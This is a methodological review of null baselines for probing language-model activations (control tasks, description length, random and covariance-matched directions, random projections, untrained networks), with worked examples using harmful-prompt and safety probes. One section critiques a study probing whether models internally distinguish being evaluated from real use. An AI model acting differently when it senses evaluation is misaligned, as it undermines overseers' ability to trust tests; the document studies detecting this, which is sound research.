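Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first recurrent layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, but it was more selective on the second.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

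Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer's vectors because that layer is closer to the word embeddings. A probe can use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech, which may explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy. With the one-hidden-layer MLP probe, the first layer again had higher accuracy than the second (97.3% vs. 97.0%) but lower selectivity (4.5 vs. 8.8).

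The second layer's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where its accuracy was 6.0 points lower. Its part-of-speech accuracy was also 0.6 points lower. This is good evidence that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, but not that part of speech is easier to read. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. The same caution applies to any plot of selectivity by layer, since selectivity can rise without the concept becoming easier to read.

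The bilinear probe did not show this reversal on dependencies. Its selectivity was 6.7 at the first layer and 6.2 at the second, although the paper's text describes the second layer as more selective across all probes.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R:

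I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but apart from sampling error, it is never higher than a probe's average loss in predicting the labels (its cross-entropy). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is, and there is no difference between a representation that encodes the label and a probe that has learned the task.

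They also object to the design of control tasks. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves one almost perfectly. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. And they see no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language requires memorizing vocabulary.

The two groups also disagree about what a probe's errors mean. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that the MLP, being more flexible, was combining features for plural endings and proper names, which a linear probe could not do as easily. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead because it makes fewer errors overall.

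Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound as a claim about the quantity of information, but that quantity gives a layer curve little to measure. Building on the data processing inequality, they prove that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, provided that no two inputs produce the same vector. A perfect probe would therefore score the same at every layer where this holds, and only the ease of extraction could change with depth. They acknowledge this and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. Emergence claims are about ease of extraction, so testing them requires a probe of stated, limited capacity.

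As an alternative to control tasks, they measure how much information an activation gives about a linguistic property beyond what the word's identity gives. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT did better than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. In English, BERT added 0.16 bits, compared with a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits about the part of speech. In Turkish, the estimate was −0.13 bits, although by their theory the true value cannot be negative. They attribute such results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, so their measure also depends partly on how easily a probe can extract the information.

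### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and about 3.3 bits at p = 0.1. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits used to communicate it. A probe that memorizes arbitrary labels may be accurate, but it takes many bits to describe or many examples to train.

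There are two ways to calculate the total. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p(y | x) ].

Here the sender and receiver agree in advance on α, a distribution over the weights, and β is the distribution after training. The first term, the divergence between them, is the number of bits needed to send the weights. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels y given the activations x. Weights that do not need to be precise take few bits to send.

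The online code needs only an ordinary probe:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. The sender and receiver train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of labels.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

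where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts labeled harmful or harmless and ends the blocks at prompts 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits. At one layer, the average code length per label in the remaining blocks is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 100 + 50 + 60 + 120 = 330 bits. At another layer it is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 430. The two probes predict the last block equally well, but the first layer has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to predict well. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits.

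Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The code lengths below come from the variational code; the online code gave the same ranking.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

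At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode. Code length was also more stable across probe designs. In eight of ten designs, accuracy at the embedding layer was higher for the random tags, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of the two recurrent layers also changed with the random seed. The first layer led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and the second led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another.

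The first layer ranks ahead of the second on code length, at 85 kilobits against 103, but behind it on selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control result. The random tags also take more bits at the second layer, so subtracting the real code length from the control's gives 385 kilobits for the first layer and 509 for the second, which puts the second layer ahead again. Both parts of speech and word identities are easier to extract from the first layer, but the difference is larger for word identities. The code length of the real task is the right measure of where a concept is easiest to read. The control's code length helps to establish whether the probe found more than an arbitrary mapping.

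Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the problem may lie in the test data instead. They judged that 97% of the part-of-speech test items in the corpus Hewitt and Liang used could be solved by memorizing the training data. When they removed those items, a linear probe scored 83% on BERT and 25% on a copy with random weights, so accuracy alone was enough to distinguish the two networks.

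They also question whether description length is inherently better. Under a standard approximation for a linear probe with plenty of data, the number of bits needed to encode the probe depends on the number of weights and examples, not the activations, so it would add the same amount at every layer. This objection is weaker for MLPs like those in the ELMo experiment, or for the small datasets common in safety research.

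### Building a control for safety labels

A label such as "harmful" applies to a whole prompt, and most prompts appear in a dataset only once, so giving each prompt its own random label would amount to shuffling the labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned each question in a benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D and called this a control task. If each question falls in only one cross-validation fold, this also amounts to shuffling the labels, and the control score cannot show whether the probe has memorized them.

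A control for prompts needs a unit that recurs in different prompts and that a probe could memorize. Topic is the natural choice for collections of harmful and harmless requests. Template suits datasets made by filling in sentence patterns, and named entity suits true-or-false statements such as Marks's statements about cities. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Draw a random label for each topic, template or entity, keeping the overall proportion of harmful labels close to the real one.
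2. Give every prompt the label of its unit.
3. Split the data so that each unit has different prompts in the training and test sets.
4. At every layer, train the same probe with the same settings on the real labels and on the control labels.
5. Repeat with new random labels, and report the mean control score and its spread.

Repeating the random draw matters because there are far fewer topics than words, so a single draw could resemble the real task by chance. If a dataset has 20 topics, each entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a set of random labels will match the real ones on half the topics on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

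*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to positions in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether inserting an activation from the reasoning into another run would lead the model to the right answer. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, to measure how much position alone could contribute. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so the probes had detected more than position. A safety researcher could use the same two controls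 with topics in place of positions.

### A worked example at three layers

In an invented example, a dataset has 2,000 prompts, 40 on each of 50 topics. Within each topic, 90% of the prompts have the same label. For instance, most prompts about explosives are labeled harmful, and most about baking are labeled harmless. A researcher trains the probe on 32 prompts per topic, tests it on the other eight, and averages the control over 20 draws. As a further check, they train on 40 of the topics and test on the remaining ten.

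| Layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity | Expected from topic alone (%) | Real accuracy on new topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87 | 95 | −8 | 86 | 58 |
| 16 | 93 | 85 | 8 | 78 | 84 |
| 28 | 92 | 70 | 22 | 66 | 89 |

The fifth column estimates how accurate a probe could be on the real task by memorizing each topic's usual label. A probe that recalls this label with probability c is right on 90% of prompts when it recalls correctly and on 10% when it does not, so its expected accuracy is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c). At layer 4, c is 0.95, which gives 86%, close to the real score of 87%. The estimate assumes that real topic labels are no easier to memorize than random ones, but they may be easier because harmful topics tend to resemble one another.

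Layer 16 has the highest accuracy, although its one-point lead over layer 28 amounts to four test prompts. Layer 28 has the highest selectivity, by 14 points. Selectivity rises steadily, but between layers 4 and 28 real accuracy rises by only 5 points while control accuracy falls by 25. Most of the rise in selectivity therefore comes from topics becoming harder to read, which makes it weak evidence that harmfulness emerges late.

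The last column is better evidence about harmfulness, since a probe cannot memorize labels for topics it has never seen. It shows a large improvement between layers 4 and 16 and a small one after that. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used this kind of split instead of a control task. Its probes predicted facts about the letters in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets. A control task measures how much memorized topic labels could help a probe, so running one on a split by topic would be pointless, because those labels cannot help there and the control would stay at chance.

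Real nulls can vary with depth as much as the invented one does. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for signs of memorized text in a model's activations. It included a null for how well a probe could tell sequences apart for reasons other than memorization, which reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. Comparing the probe's scores in those layers with 0.5 instead would have greatly exaggerated the evidence for memorization.

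### Selectivity as a pass mark

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used selectivity to decide which probing results to accept. For 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it tested whether adding a vector to the activations could make each of six models perform the task, and compared that with whether a probe could read the answer from the activations. The probes were MLPs that chose from the model's entire vocabulary. Nadaf counted answers as readable only if the probe ranked them in its top ten in at least 10% of test cases and beat its control by at least five percentage points.

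Of the 1,272 probes, 591 fitted their training set well, ranking the right answer in the top ten at least 95% of the time. Only 165 of these generalized, scoring 50% or more on the test set. The other 426 (72%) scored below 10%. The two groups add up to 591, so no probe that fitted its training set well scored between 10% and 50%. This gap is surprising because many of the study's best-layer scores fall in that range. Nadaf presents the 426 failures as the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, but ordinary test accuracy was enough to detect them.

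The control did change some conclusions. On the task of naming an object's color, the probes had the right answer in their top ten in 82% to 88% of test cases, which would have easily passed the first criterion. The control probes scored between 88% and 99%, so Nadaf rejected the result in all six models. There were only about eight colors, so a probe could score well by listing all of them for every object, and the control left almost no room for a real probe to do better. The top-ten score was therefore uninformative for this task, and the activations may still contain the color. Scoring only the probe's first choice would have been a fairer test.

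On other tasks, the control could distinguish strong results from weak ones. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, a probe for a word's first letter scored 91% and its control scored 35%. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 33% on the same task and its control scored 31%, so Nadaf rejected the result even though it was well above the 10% threshold.

Nadaf's control mainly measured how much a probe could gain from some answers being more common than others, not memorization in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Each input, such as a country, had one random label across eight prompt templates, and all eight versions went on the same side of the train-test split. The test inputs therefore never appeared in training, so memorizing labels could not help. Splitting the data by template would have put the same country in both sets with the same random label, and the control score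 would then have shown how much the probe could memorize.

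## Random directions and random projections

Shuffled labels and control tasks both require training a new probe, but a random-direction baseline requires no training. It projects activations onto directions drawn at random. Probes often beat this baseline very easily because a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but it can be unexpectedly hard to beat when a few of those dimensions have very large values.

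### The procedure

1. Draw a vector g of d independent standard normal numbers, where d is the number of dimensions in an activation.
2. Divide it by its length to get v = g/‖g‖. All directions are then equally likely, so the draw is called isotropic.
3. Project every held-out activation h onto it, which gives the score s = h · v.
4. Compute the AUROC of the scores against the real labels.
5. Repeat with many new directions.

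Reversing a direction reverses the order of every pair of scores, so apart from ties

AUROC(−v) = 1 − AUROC(v).

If a random direction v scores 0.9, its reverse, −v, scores 0.1. Since v and −v are equally likely to be drawn, the average over many draws is 0.5 whatever the data. The average can therefore stay flat at 0.5 across layers even when half the draws score near 0.9 and half near 0.1.

Training sets a probe's sign, so a fair comparison is between the probe's AUROC and the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each random direction. The spread across random directions is also informative. The p-value uses the same formula as for a shuffle, with random directions in place of permutations. *Geometric Evolution Maps* used ten random directions per concept and model, and notes that p therefore could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any one concept-model pair.

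Some spread comes from sampling error alone. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples and no signal, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)],

which is about 0.041 for 100 examples per class. The larger of the two values then averages about 0.53, not 0.5.

### What a random direction can separate

How far a random direction gets depends on the shape of the data, as some invented activations with 4,096 dimensions show. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, then

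AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where the gap is the distance between the class means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, along any fixed direction, so it typically picks up 1/64 of the gap.

Suppose first that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and the class means are 10 apart. A probe along the line between the means makes almost no errors. Along a typical random direction, the means are only 10/64, or 0.16, apart and the noise is still 1, so the AUROC is only 0.54. Even a one-in-a-thousand direction reaches only about 0.64. Two groups that hardly overlap therefore have nearly the same distribution along almost every direction, so beating random directions proves little. Any property that differs between the groups, such as length or authorship, would give a probe direction that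 beats them too. With 100 examples per class, this difference between the means would widen the spread of the random AUROCs only from 0.041 to about 0.06.

Now suppose that a single coordinate carries the whole difference between the classes. Its class means are 20 apart, its standard deviation within each class is 10, and every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best possible probe uses only this coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.92. A typical random direction has a gap of 20/64, or 0.31, between class means and a standard deviation of √[(10/64)² + 0.1²], or 0.19, within each class. Its AUROC is 0.88, or 0.12 if the direction's sign is reversed. The classes differ along thousands of directions because nearly every direction includes a little of this one coordinate, and the others add too little noise to hide the difference.

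If the noise in the other coordinates rises from 0.1 to 1, the probe still scores 0.92, but the score of a typical random direction falls to 0.59. The probe looks special again, although it still only reads the coordinate that varies most.

### Directions that match the data

Isotropic draws perform poorly in that last case because most of each one lies in dimensions where the activations barely vary. A covariance-matched null draws directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them. The researcher samples g from a normal distribution with mean zero and the covariance of the activations, then normalizes it as before. There is no need to compute the covariance matrix. Subtracting the mean activation from each of the n activations and adding up the results with random normal weights z₁ to zₙ,

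g = z₁(h₁ − h̄) + … + zₙ(hₙ − h̄),

gives the same distribution of directions.

The table compares the two nulls on the invented activations. Each entry for a null is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for a typical draw.

| Activations | Best probe | Isotropic | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 1 everywhere, means 10 apart | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| One large coordinate, noise of 0.1 elsewhere | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
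| One large coordinate, noise of 1 elsewhere | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

In the bottom row, the choice of null changes the conclusion, because the probe beats a typical isotropic direction by 0.33 but a typical matched one by only 0.02. The top row shows a side effect of matching. The covariance includes the difference between the classes, so matched directions tend to align with that difference. Computing the covariance within each class brings the top row's matched entry back to 0.54 and leaves the other two matched entries at 0.92 and 0.88.

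Neuroscientists have used such nulls for a decade. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, a 2016 paper, found that brain activity before a movement and activity during it occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces (sets of directions). Two subspaces may be nearly perpendicular just because there are many dimensions, so the researchers estimated how much overlap to expect by sampling 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a 2026 paper, used 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces in the same way.

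Comparison with the matched null has already overturned one surprising finding about language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Earlier work on the small model GPT-2 had found that the approximation errors changed the model's predictions far more than isotropic perturbations of the same length, and had called the errors pathological. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with perturbations that matched the covariance of real activations. These perturbations generally had effects close to those of the errors, though the match varied by layer. The errors had looked unusual mainly because isotropic perturbations have little effect on predictions.

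The same weakness affects claims about how much of the activations' variance a direction accounts for. A random isotropic direction accounts for 1/d of the total variance on average, whatever the data. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a direction fitted to annotators' energy scores accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations, more than any of 500 random directions. The random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, matching 1/d for about 2,040 and 386 dimensions. The result shows that the representations vary more than average along the fitted direction, as they would along many directions unrelated to energy.

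Ablation has the same problem. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two classes by 66.3% on average, and the median ratio of this reduction to that from removing a random direction was about 2,550. But removing a random direction reduces the separation by about 1/d, so in 4,096 dimensions any direction that removes 66.3% will have a ratio of about 2,700. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its control, which removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the one under study. The random subspace carried a much smaller share of the activations, so the comparison could not distinguish a subspace that matters for its content from one that the model uses a lot. The study also drew only one random subspace and reused it in three training runs, which measures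 variation between runs but not between subspaces.

### When the matched null is too strict

In the second row of the table, typical matched directions do as well as the best possible probe, so no probe could pass. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found the same problem in real models. The test used overlap instead of AUROC. Overlap is how much of a direction lies inside a subspace, here one of three moral concepts, and the result was compared with covariance-matched directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension held 59% of the variance, and nearly all the matched directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of their overlap with the moral subspace was 0.92, where 1 means lying entirely inside, so even a direction made up almost wholly of moral concepts could not have stood out from them.

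A useful warning sign is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single component has all the variance. It was 1.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest dimension held 32% of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before computing either the probe's direction or the null, which raised the ratios to 39 and 89. In OLMo-3, where no dimension held more than 1.4%, the test gave the same verdict with and without this step.

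In the invented example with one large coordinate, standardizing the activations lowers the score of a typical random direction from 0.88 to about 0.51, while the best probe stays at 0.92. This is consistent with the matched null, because almost any direction separates the classes on the original scale, but only one coordinate does after standardizing. Reporting both results and checking what the large coordinate responds to is more informative than choosing a single null.

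Large dimensions may also affect some token positions and not others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matched null at the end of the prompt was only 0.148, and standardizing barely changed it. But activations at the end of the prompt, where most safety probes are applied, had participation ratios of only about 9 to 15 in four models. They varied along so few dimensions that random directions overlapped a good deal by chance. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson tested moral directions held out when building the moral subspace. Their overlap with the subspace was between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A test that misses known moral directions cannot show that another direction is not moral, which is a good reason to include a direction with a known answer whenever a negative result matters.

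Matching random directions to the activations' covariance can also make a null too lenient. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that, after the embedding layer, activations in 17 models tended to vary little along concept directions. Covariance-matched draws rarely point in such low-variance directions, so a probe for one of these concepts would beat them easily. Random directions showed the same tendency to some extent, but concept directions showed it more strongly in 13 of the 17 models.

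### How close a null comes to the real direction

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three kinds of random direction. They steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic, built by averaging the differences between paired activations. They then steered it with 320 random directions of each kind, adjusting the strength so that all of them disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The first kind was isotropic, and the second lay within the top eight principal components of the activations. The third was built from the same pairs as the real vector, but with the sign of each difference chosen by a coin flip, much like shuffling labels within pairs.

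| Null directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of steering effect | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector had an effect of 4.23. It passed the preregistered test on its average effect against the first two nulls but failed against random signs, where the corrected p-value was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01. Much of this difference is explained by how similar the null directions were to the real vector. Isotropic directions were almost perpendicular to it, while a quarter of the random-sign directions had a cosine above 0.5 with it. The four random-sign directions that beat the real vector were nearly copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

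Luo and colleagues still consider the randomization valid if either sign was equally likely for each pair. However, a failure to beat the null is less informative, because the null directions contain much of the real direction. They recommend publishing the distribution of cosines between the null directions and the real one, which requires no further model runs. Their results concern steering, but the same check applies to a probe.

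### Random directions in a study of evaluation awareness

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, asked whether six open-weight models distinguish being tested from being used. At each layer, they computed a direction by averaging the activation differences within 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt addressed a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then projected 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 real user prompts from WildChat onto that direction. In every model, the AUROC for separating the two sets was above 0.7 at the best layer. As a control, they repeated the test with random isotropic directions from ten seeds. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer in every model, with little spread.

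Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but the control cannot show that. Random directions would average near 0.5 on any data. The narrow band does rule out the possibility that a few very large coordinates separated MASK from WildChat, as in the second row of the invented example, because single draws would then have scattered toward 0.9 and 0.1. It does not rule out a direction for topic, style or length, which they acknowledge differ between the two sources, or for prompt format, a known confound in such probes. Any of these would also beat random directions. They argue that a style direction is unlikely because their 16 pairs match in style and length. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on how they built the probe, not on the random directions.

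The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test prompts changed between seeds. The band shows only the variation between directions if the prompts stayed the same, but it also includes sampling error if they changed.

At some layers, the learned direction scored well below 0.5. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging the scores over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. An AUROC of 0.3 shows as much separation as 0.7 for a random direction, because its sign is arbitrary, but a probe's sign is part of the claim. Here the probe separated the two sources but scored benchmark prompts as more like real use than the real prompts. Heidari and colleagues count this as real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark. Anyone who counts separation of either sign should also compare it with the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each random direction.

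The random directions were much more useful in another part of the study, which tested whether the probe's score predicted what the models said. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 answers from each model for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues correlated these ratings with the probe's scores and took the largest absolute correlation over all layers. Absolute values don't cancel out as AUROCs do, so random directions give a null well above zero, and comparing the probe's correlations with zero would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. The baseline was the highest value over the random seeds. The probe fell below it in four of the six models and beat it modestly in the other two, with 0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 in Olmo3-7B.

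### Random projection is compression

A random projection maps each activation onto many random directions, and the researcher then trains a probe on the result. This control is easy to confuse with the random-direction baseline, which uses a single direction chosen without the labels. In a random projection, the probe can use the labels to find the best combination of the random directions, so it can still recover much of the signal.

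The invented activations show how much. With noise of 1 everywhere and class means 10 apart, projecting 4,096 dimensions onto k random ones leaves an effective gap of about

10 × √(k/4096)

standard deviations. For k = 64, that is 1.25, and the best probe on the projected data has an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a typical single direction. With one large coordinate and noise of 0.1 elsewhere, the projection loses almost nothing, and the best probe still scores 0.92. A researcher who took these scores for chance would conclude that there was little or no signal in data that was full of it.

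Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five models for five factors that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. They compared the full probes with probes that used a projection to 64 dimensions, and correctly described the projection as "a compression comparison, not a label-independent chance baseline". The full probes generally did better than the compressed ones. They also beat probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near 50% balanced accuracy. The shuffled-label comparison is the one that shows the factors were readable. Yu and colleagues also used a text-only classifier to test how well the wording alone predicted the factors.

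If a probe loses accuracy when the activations are compressed, the projection may have discarded part of the signal, or the cause may be that a probe with 64 weights has less capacity than one with thousands. If the probe stays accurate, the result is easier to interpret, because a probe with so few weights cannot memorize many arbitrary labels. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *What are They Thinking?*, where they trained probes to detect whether a text expresses ambition. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance instead of random ones. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe was 74% accurate with 20 dimensions, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. When they randomized the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. The probe with 80 dimensions therefore kept about three quarters of its margin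 over chance, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for most of its accuracy. It could still be detecting something that goes with ambition rather than ambition itself.

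## Untrained networks with the same architecture

An untrained-network baseline tests whether a probe's result depends on training. Shuffled labels, control tasks and random directions can't test this because they all use the trained model's activations. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the weights with random numbers, runs the same prompts through the network and trains the same probe at the same layers. If the probe does as well as it did on the trained model, its score on the trained model is not evidence that the model learned to compute the label. Probes often do well on untrained networks because much of the input can still be decoded from the activations of random layers.

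### Why random layers keep the input readable

A random network assigns each token an arbitrary starting vector, but it uses the same vector in every prompt. A probe can therefore learn from labeled examples that the vector for "bomb" goes with harmful requests. This association comes from the labels, so the probe can learn it even though the network has learned nothing about bombs.

The embedding also persists through the layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. If each of the 24 modules in a 12-layer network adds a vector equal in length to the embedding but pointing in an unrelated direction, the embedding makes up only 1/25 of the squared length of the final activation. But random modules don't tend to cancel the embedding, so a linear probe with enough training examples can still detect it.

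Most safety probes read the last token, which depends on attention for information about the rest of the prompt, and even random attention provides some. In an untrained GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores that decide how much attention each token gets have a standard deviation of about 0.3. About two thirds of the tokens therefore get between 0.74 and 1.36 times the typical weight, and the last position receives roughly an average of all the tokens so far. An untrained network should thus reproduce part of the jump that Zhou and colleagues found at the last token, from chance at the embedding to nearly 80% after the first layer, but finding out how much would require running the baseline.

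Random layers can even make a label easier to read than it was in the input. Take two features, a and b, each either on (1) or off (0), and a layer of neurons that each add up their inputs with random weights and output zero if the sum is negative. (This rule is called a ReLU.) A researcher averages the outputs of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign, and subtracts the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. With standard normal weights, the result is as follows:

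| Features on | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The difference is a weighted sum of the neurons, so a linear probe can compute it and use it to detect "a AND b" in an untrained layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that one layer of random neurons makes every pairwise AND of m features readable to within an error ε, as long as only a few features are on at once. The number of neurons required grows roughly as 1/ε² and very slowly with m.

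### Random encoders as baselines

Researchers studying sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector, began using random networks as a baseline in 2018 and 2019. Several had noticed that recurrent networks classified sentences well without any training, and some concluded that the architecture itself suited language. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) asked how much training improved these encoders. They passed pretrained word vectors through three kinds of random encoder and trained only a logistic regression on the output. They expected this to work because Thomas Cover had shown in 1965 that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a space with more dimensions.

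On ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large labeled dataset. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train, though SkipThought used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that most of the power of such systems came from the word vectors.

The number of dimensions mattered as well. Pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy on classifying questions by type, while randomly projecting the same vectors to 4,096 dimensions before pooling gave 88.8%. A random baseline with fewer dimensions than the trained model is therefore too easy to beat, which is a good reason to keep the architecture identical.

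Trained models sometimes have a larger lead. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes did significantly worse on a random network than on trained ones, averaged over 247 tasks about the grammatical forms of words. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced everything above them with random matrices. They found that the number of bits needed to send the labels differed greatly between the trained and random versions, although earlier work had found high probing accuracy on random networks.

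*Probing via Prompting* (2022) goes further, arguing that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on a random network because probing is meant to reveal what a model learned in pretraining. But if the words of a prompt give away the label, a good probe will find it in a random network too, and this standard penalizes the probe for detecting information that is present. The researcher should compare the probe's scores on the trained and random networks rather than look for a weaker probe.

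### What each variant isolates

There are several ways to remove what a network has learned, and they leave different things in place.

| Change to the network | What a probe can still use | What a margin over it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all weights | Which words the prompt contains and, to some extent, their order | Training helped, in the embeddings or in the layers |
| Redraw the layers, keep trained embeddings | The same, plus what the embeddings encode about each word | Training the layers helped |
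| Permute the weights within each matrix | Much the same as redrawing all weights, with trained weight sizes | The arrangement of the weights matters, not only their sizes |
| Go back to an early training checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Later training helped |

A claim that a network computed a label should be tested against a null that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the other weights. Trained embeddings place "rifle" near "pistol", so a probe whose training data includes only one of these words can still classify the other, which random embeddings don't allow. A probe on a trained model could therefore score much higher than one on a fully random model even if the trained layers after the embeddings did nothing useful.

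Redrawing the layers' weights also requires choosing their scale. If the new weights are very small, the layers barely change the residual stream and the null stays at the embedding's score, while very large weights make the embedding a negligible part of the stream. Permuting the existing weights avoids this choice, but the permutation has to differ from row to row. Applying the same permutation to every row of the embedding matrix only reorders the coordinates, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

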